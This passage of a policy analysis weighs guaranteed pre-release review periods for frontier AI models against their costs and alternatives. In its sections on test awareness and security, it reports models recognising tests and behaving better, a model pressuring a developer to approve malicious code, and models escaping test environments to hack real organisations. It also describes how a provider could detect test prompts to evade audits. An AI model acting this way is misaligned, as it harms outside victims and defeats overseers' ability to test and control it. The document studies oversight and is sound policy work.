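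Services from honest providers also vary. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own temperature, default prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them, so these choices can look like substitution when a service is compared with a single reference setup. One response is to design tests that are insensitive to these choices. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of small temperature changes, though it also flagged 61% of large changes in reasoning effort. Customers checking whether a provider is cheating would not want a test to flag changes in effort, but safety reviewers would, because more effort can make a model more capable.

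A checker with a trusted copy of the weights can do much better than one without. In the method used by Karvonen and colleagues, the service and the checker share a random seed, which determines the random choices in sampling. The checker then runs the service's answer through the trusted copy to see whether it would have picked the same tokens. Even identical models may not match exactly, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and the server's other work. In one experiment they cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 different answers. With a shared seed, however, more than 98% of tokens matched, and 300 tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit copy almost perfectly. Small temperature changes were harder to detect when the service and the checker used different GPUs.

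### Who can run which check

| Check | Internal reviewers | Contracted reviewers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and component list | Compute the hashes and compare them at release | Keep a copy and watch the comparison | Can't check a published hash without the weights |
| Hardware attestation | Inspect the serving software and approve its measurements | Check signed reports against approved measurements | Can check reports only if the service supplies them |
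| Replay with a shared seed | Well suited, since they can reach the weights | Only if the developer runs a trusted copy for them | Only for models with public weights |
| Harmful-answer rate | Can run it at scale | Well suited, with answers saved from the review | Risky, because the developer may close their accounts |
| Model Equality Testing | Useful for routine monitoring | Well suited, with answers saved from the review | Can detect changes since an earlier date, but not since the review |

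Any test on the live service can fail if the provider recognises the testers and treats them differently. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could spot well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Reviewers should therefore use unpublished prompts, mix them with everyday ones and send them from ordinary customer accounts. The contract should permit this, because an account that sends 1,000 harmful requests will probably trigger the developer's misuse monitoring. An internal reviewer could hold the list of test accounts and keep it from the launch team.

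The contract should also specify what happens when a check fails. If the hash doesn't match on release day, the release should stop until the developer explains the mismatch. A failed statistical test should first be repeated on a fresh sample, because at the 5% level a weekly check of an unchanged service would raise a false alarm two or three times a year. If the second test confirms the difference, the developer should identify the cause by a fixed deadline or restore the reviewed version.

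## Weighing a guarantee against its costs and alternatives

A promise of 20 business days with a frozen checkpoint may not be worth making, even if the developer can prove it kept the promise. The argument for a guarantee depends on three claims: some faults take weeks to find, the people who set the launch date benefit from an early launch, and a review period is harder to shorten if it was promised before anyone knew the launch date. If any of these is false, setting the review time case by case might work just as well.

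### The case for a guarantee

Reviewers can misjudge a fault they have already found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. If the review had ended after the first analysis, CAISI would have reported the flaws as harmless. The case is evidence that some findings take several steps, but OpenAI doesn't give the time between the two judgments, so a drafter can't use it to decide how many weeks to allow.

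The evidence for a review period of weeks is thinner. For example, an anonymous tester recalled that some of GPT‑4's dangerous abilities emerged two months into testing, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in the time available. In a related case, three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach first had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident". With more days, the researchers could have read more of the material themselves, but their investigation involved far more records than a release review normally produces.

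The claim about launch dates has better support. OpenAI invited staff to GPT‑4o's launch party before its safety tests had begun. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, a company can easily persuade itself that it has to cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed the 2026 security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on companies moving too fast to do things well. Neither Hobbhahn nor Toner is neutral, since Apollo sells evaluations and Toner left the board after supporting an attempt to remove Sam Altman.

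A developer that weighed only its own gains and losses, even perfectly, would test a model for less time than the public would want. It gets the whole benefit of launching early but bears only part of the harm from a bad launch. OpenAI lost out when it had to withdraw its flattering version of GPT‑4o, but if a model helps someone attack a hospital, part of the harm falls on strangers.

Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators is a recent test of whether an advance promise is hard to weaken. He made it in September 2026, and the terms OpenAI announced in November were narrower. The promise didn't prevent this, but it made the change easy to see, and critics pointed it out within a day. Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who had watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why those negotiations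 were happening at all after Altman's public commitment.

The term "employee-like" is also more open to argument than "20 business days". OpenAI can say that its assessors get some of the same resources as its researchers, and critics can reply that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages. A developer that promised 20 business days and gave 12 couldn't argue that it had kept its promise. The case for a guarantee is therefore strongest when it sets a number of days and defines how they are counted, and much weaker when it promises only "adequate time".

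### What four weeks cost

Twenty business days are about four calendar weeks. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the median time a model spends at the top of the organisation's capability index is about seven weeks. A developer that added four weeks to its schedule could therefore lose more than half of its model's time in the lead. Half of all leading models stay at the top for less than the median, and a model that would have led for only three weeks would never lead after a four-week delay.

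The loss depends heavily on whether competitors wait too. Suppose developer A would launch on 1 March and developer B would overtake it seven weeks later, on 19 April:

| Who waits four more weeks | A launches | B launches | A's time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 March | 19 April | 7 weeks |
| Only A | 29 March | 19 April | 3 weeks |
| Both | 29 March | 17 May | 7 weeks |

A shared rule removes the competitive penalty in this example, although customers get both models four weeks later. The rule would also add less delay than the table shows, because developers already spend some time on review. A company that now allows two weeks would add only two more. Launches don't have to become less frequent, since the developer can train its next model while reviewers test the current one. Without enough reviewers, though, each model would have to wait for the review of the previous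 one to finish.

The difficulty is getting every developer to adopt the rule. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, slightly behind the best American ones, in December 2025 with a system card that did not mention pre-release safety testing. DeepSeek may have tested the model without publishing the results. If a developer outside the rule were three weeks behind A, making A wait four weeks would put that developer a week ahead. Transformer notes that releases like DeepSeek's strengthen the argument of American companies that want to cut corners, which is that if dangerous models will exist anyway, one more makes little difference.

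This reasoning is weaker than it looks. A second untested model gives attackers another set of abilities and weaknesses to exploit, and the leader's model is by definition the more capable of the two. Hurrying also doesn't make a rival's model safer. The example does show that a company acting alone takes a real commercial risk, which is a good reason to prefer a rule that covers as many frontier developers as possible. Most of the large American developers have already signed the EU Code, so turning its example of 20 business days into a firm minimum would probably be easier than negotiating a new agreement.

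Delay can also harm the public. People who defend computer networks might use a new model to find and repair flaws, but they would have to wait for it like everyone else. A developer could give them earlier access under supervision. The developer may also need to release an urgent repair before reviewers have finished. A rule for such repairs could follow the exception that lets American banks use an unvalidated model when the need is urgent, but add an expiry date.

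### When a minimum becomes a target

A guaranteed minimum might become the normal length of a review, or even the maximum. A launch team that knows about a 20-day minimum will plan to launch on day 21, and a reviewer who would have received 30 days before the rule may find it harder to ask for the extra ten.

Research on drug approvals is often relevant to concerns about reviewing to a deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deadlines for deciding on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found severe safety problems in 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label.

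The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers revised their figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new ones, which cover 1993 to 2005:

| Approved | Drugs | Share with severe safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a deadline | 88 | 15% |
| At other times | 226 | 5% |

The revision cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had also missed many. He put his raw data online.

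The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs out of 88 and 11 out of 226. If the two groups had the same underlying risk, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the FDA might take longer over drugs for very sick patients, and those drugs might also be more likely to need a warning later.

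Carpenter and three other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012 that drew similar criticism. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 paper left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link) and contained clear errors. After correcting the data and including some of those factors, they found that the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Their comment doesn't directly refute the 2008 figures, since it addresses only the 2012 paper, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on them.

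Even if the original finding is right, it applies more directly to a maximum than to a minimum. Reviewers must finish by an FDA deadline, but a minimum review period only sets how long a developer must wait, so reviewers who still have doubts on day 20 can keep working. The minimum acts as a deadline only if the developer has already announced a launch for day 21. A guarantee could prevent this by barring the developer from announcing a date until reviewers have reported.

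Even if every developer gave exactly 20 days, most contracted reviewers would be much better off than they have been.

### Weak tests and models that notice them

A longer review period helps little if the reviewer's tests measure the wrong thing. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. She thinks evaluations are less accurate for a system with tools than for a single model, and less accurate still for several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

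A model may also recognise that it is being tested. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* (Greek for "I think you're testing me") relays a Guardian report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of realising the conversation was artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios. A model that realises this tends to follow its rules more strictly, so the test can understate what it would do elsewhere.

The effect of extra runs depends on how often recognition happens. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share $p$ of real situations of some kind, and that it recognises a share $q$ of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, reviewers need about

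$$n \approx \frac{3}{p(1-q)}$$

independent runs. With $p = 1/1000$, the figure rises from 3,000 to about 3,450 if the model recognises 13% of tests at random, which is a minor nuisance. At 90% it reaches 30,000, and if the model recognises every test of that kind, no number of runs is enough. The average could also be misleading. A model might recognise few tests overall but nearly all of those that offer it a chance to do something dramatic, which are the ones that matter most here.

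The objection is right about repeating the same tests for longer, but it is less convincing about review time in general, because reviewers can use the time to improve the tests. Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 results that its scenarios needed to look more like ordinary use. Someone has to write those scenarios, try them on the model, read its responses and revise them. A five-day review doesn't leave time for that, so reviewers have to rely on the tests they already have.

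When METR complained about the short time it had with o3, it also wrote that testing a model's capabilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as Briefly quotes it. A developer can't fairly cite that limit as a reason to ignore the need for more time. But a developer could keep its guarantee perfectly and still release a dangerous model, so a completed review period doesn't prove that a model is safe.

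### Security during a longer review

Outside reviewers sometimes work with models whose safeguards the developer has lowered, and a longer review extends the time such a model is in use at another organisation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. It attributed the incidents to a combination of the test configurations, the controls around the tests and the growing abilities of recent models.

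Other AI developers had similar trouble. Irregular, a contractor that helps run cybersecurity tests, mistakenly gave a Meta model access to the internet, and the model broke into a real company with the same name as the fictitious one in the test. Anthropic linked three incidents with its own models to the same mistake by Irregular, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The British government's institute reported that an Anthropic model it was testing tried to pressure a human software developer into approving malicious code, but the developer refused.

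If each day of testing carried the same small chance of an escape, 20 days would carry nearly four times the risk of five. At 0.1% a day, the total would rise from about 0.5% to 2%. That added risk is serious when the escaped model is good at hacking.

However, the risk per day isn't fixed. Irregular's mistake could have caused an incident on the first morning of a short review. Security specialists told The Philadelphia Inquirer that companies could have stopped the escapes or noticed them sooner by monitoring tests closely and running them on systems with no outside connection. Both precautions take time to set up, so a rushed review could easily be more dangerous than a longer one. The guarantee could require reviewers to confirm that the test environment is isolated before the review clock starts, and let either side stop the tests immediately if something goes wrong. The clock would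 pause until they had fixed the problem.

The developer could also keep the work on its own premises, as Anthropic does with some evaluators. This leaves fewer places where things can go wrong, but OpenAI's experience shows that a developer's own test environment can fail too.

Companies worry about losing secrets as well as losing control of a model. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. This risk depends more on the depth of access than on its length, since a reviewer who can only send prompts and read answers learns little about how the developer trained the model, even in a month.

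### Dangers that come before release

A review before release can come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before launch suits products that mainly endanger their customers, such as cars and toys, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended while helping with the company's research. A test run after months of internal use does nothing to prevent these harms during those months.

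Incidents in 2026 made this argument much less hypothetical. During cybersecurity tests in May and June, a group of OpenAI's models learned to bypass their environment's limits and reach the internet, and staff took weeks to notice. Staff repaired the system, but the models escaped again two days later. OpenAI learned of the second escape only in July, when Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked the company. Anthropic's staff also did not notice at first that its models had reached real organisations outside their tests.

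A minimum period before release would not have prevented these incidents, because the models had not been released yet and the escapes happened during some of the tests. A frozen checkpoint would not have helped either. A release guarantee covers only part of the danger, and perhaps a shrinking part as companies use their models more for their own research.

METR considers release tests probably necessary, because they can prevent harm such as criminals using a public model for cyberattacks, but it wants more effort to go to other safeguards. It recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models will be able to do, secure the weights, monitor how staff and AI agents use the models, and disclose more about all of these. It also points out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model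 from its public service, but somebody could steal the weights once they exist.

A developer could apply the same two guarantees to internal use. Before most employees got a new model, reviewers would have a minimum number of days with the version those employees would use. This period would have to be shorter than 20 business days, because otherwise the company would wait eight weeks in total. The review would concentrate on the model's hacking ability, its tendencies and internal monitoring. Another option is a repeating assessment like METR's. According to the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

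### Embedded evaluators

The most prominent alternative is to place outside evaluators inside the company throughout development, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed shortly before Altman made his promise. The arrangements that followed differ a great deal:

| Evaluator and developer | Length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not stated | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
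| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated |
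| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can publicly question the decision without revealing what was removed.

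UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares this arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Bank inspectors have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Even legal authority isn't always enough, since the OCC had it and still failed to notice that JPMorgan had changed its risk model.

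Apollo has less freedom at OpenAI. The company chooses which employees the assessors can speak with, and if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to additional people. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

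Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, cautious employees could decide it is safer to stay quiet, and evaluators who depend on conversations would then learn less.

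Financial ties between reviewers and developers also complicate the arrangement. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The same principle would be sensible for reviewers contracted to do pre-release reviews.

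Embedded evaluators can investigate dangers that a release review would miss, such as a training method that rewards deception. They also learn the company's systems, which should save them set-up time. But none of the assessments at OpenAI covers a particular release, and Mowshowitz points out that none checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Embedding is therefore a poor substitute for a guarantee but could be a very good way to enforce one. METR's team at Anthropic has access to internal tools and can publish without permission. If Anthropic promised its other reviewers 20 days with a frozen checkpoint, the team could probably determine when those reviewers received it, whether it changed and when the model was released. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and the six people on the team aren't reviewing other companies' releases.

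### Safety cases, staged release and earlier testing

OpenAI's proposal that developers document their safety case before continuing a frontier training run would address danger earlier than any release review. It would also require the developer to explain why the run is safe, which is a better test than whether enough days have passed. But the developer writes the explanation, and a skilled writer can make a weak argument look complete. An independent reviewer has to read it, check the evidence and ask for what is missing. This takes time, as testing does, so a company that adopted safety cases would still have to decide how long to allow for reviewing them.

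A developer can instead release a model in stages, starting with a few customers and expanding if nothing goes wrong. Real use produces situations that testers never thought of. A staged release can also let the developer fix faults before they affect many people, as long as it runs the model on its own servers. However, early customers may not notice harmful behavior if they find it pleasant, even though they notice when a model breaks. In OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT‑4o update, users seemed to like the model.

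Staged release doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely. For such a model, the review before release is the last chance to stop a harmful version from spreading, so the case for a full minimum period is stronger than for a model the developer can switch off.

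For other models, a guarantee could split the review period between release stages. Reviewers might have ten business days before the first outside customer gets access and another ten before the general public does. This would cut the initial delay to about two weeks, but reviewers would need to finish testing for the most severe dangers in the first ten days.

Testing in parallel with training would reduce the delay without exposing customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has used outside evaluations on early checkpoints since GPT‑4.

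The illustrative 20-day schedule shows roughly how much time this could save. Suppose reviewers complete the two days of set-up and half of the eight days of elicitation on an early checkpoint. After the freeze, the tests, remaining elicitation, report and response would take 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14 days. Red-teaming runs in parallel with the tests and elicitation but takes ten days, and the report and response add six, so the developer would wait 16 days rather than 20. If reviewers could also do two days of red-teaming early, the wait would fall to 14 days.

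That saves about a week, which matters when a model may hold the lead for only seven weeks. But early work counts only if it still applies to the frozen checkpoint. Set-up and repairs to faulty tests usually do, while findings about refusals and tendencies often don't. A developer that wants credit for early testing should agree with the reviewers beforehand on which tasks can be done early, and still guarantee them a set number of days with the frozen checkpoint.

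### GPT‑6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT‑6.1 Astra after safety tests is a strong argument against the need for any fixed period. The company stopped a launch, at real commercial cost, without attributing the decision to a minimum review period. The decision seems to have depended on the tests finding a problem and on somebody having the authority and will to act on it. The JPMorgan case also suggests that authority matters, since its reviewers had doubts but too little standing to insist on them.

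The circumstances were unusual, though. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 state attorneys general had warned OpenAI that it might have broken the law, which gave it strong reasons to be careful. Its behaviour then is a poor guide to what it would do under less scrutiny, with a competitor about to launch and test results that look mostly fine.

A guaranteed 20-day review period is most useful to a reviewer who has not yet found a problem. A reviewer who finds a serious fault on day three can ask the developer to stop at once because of the fault, without relying on the guarantee. If the reviewer has found nothing by then, the only argument for taking the remaining 17 days is that the work is unfinished.
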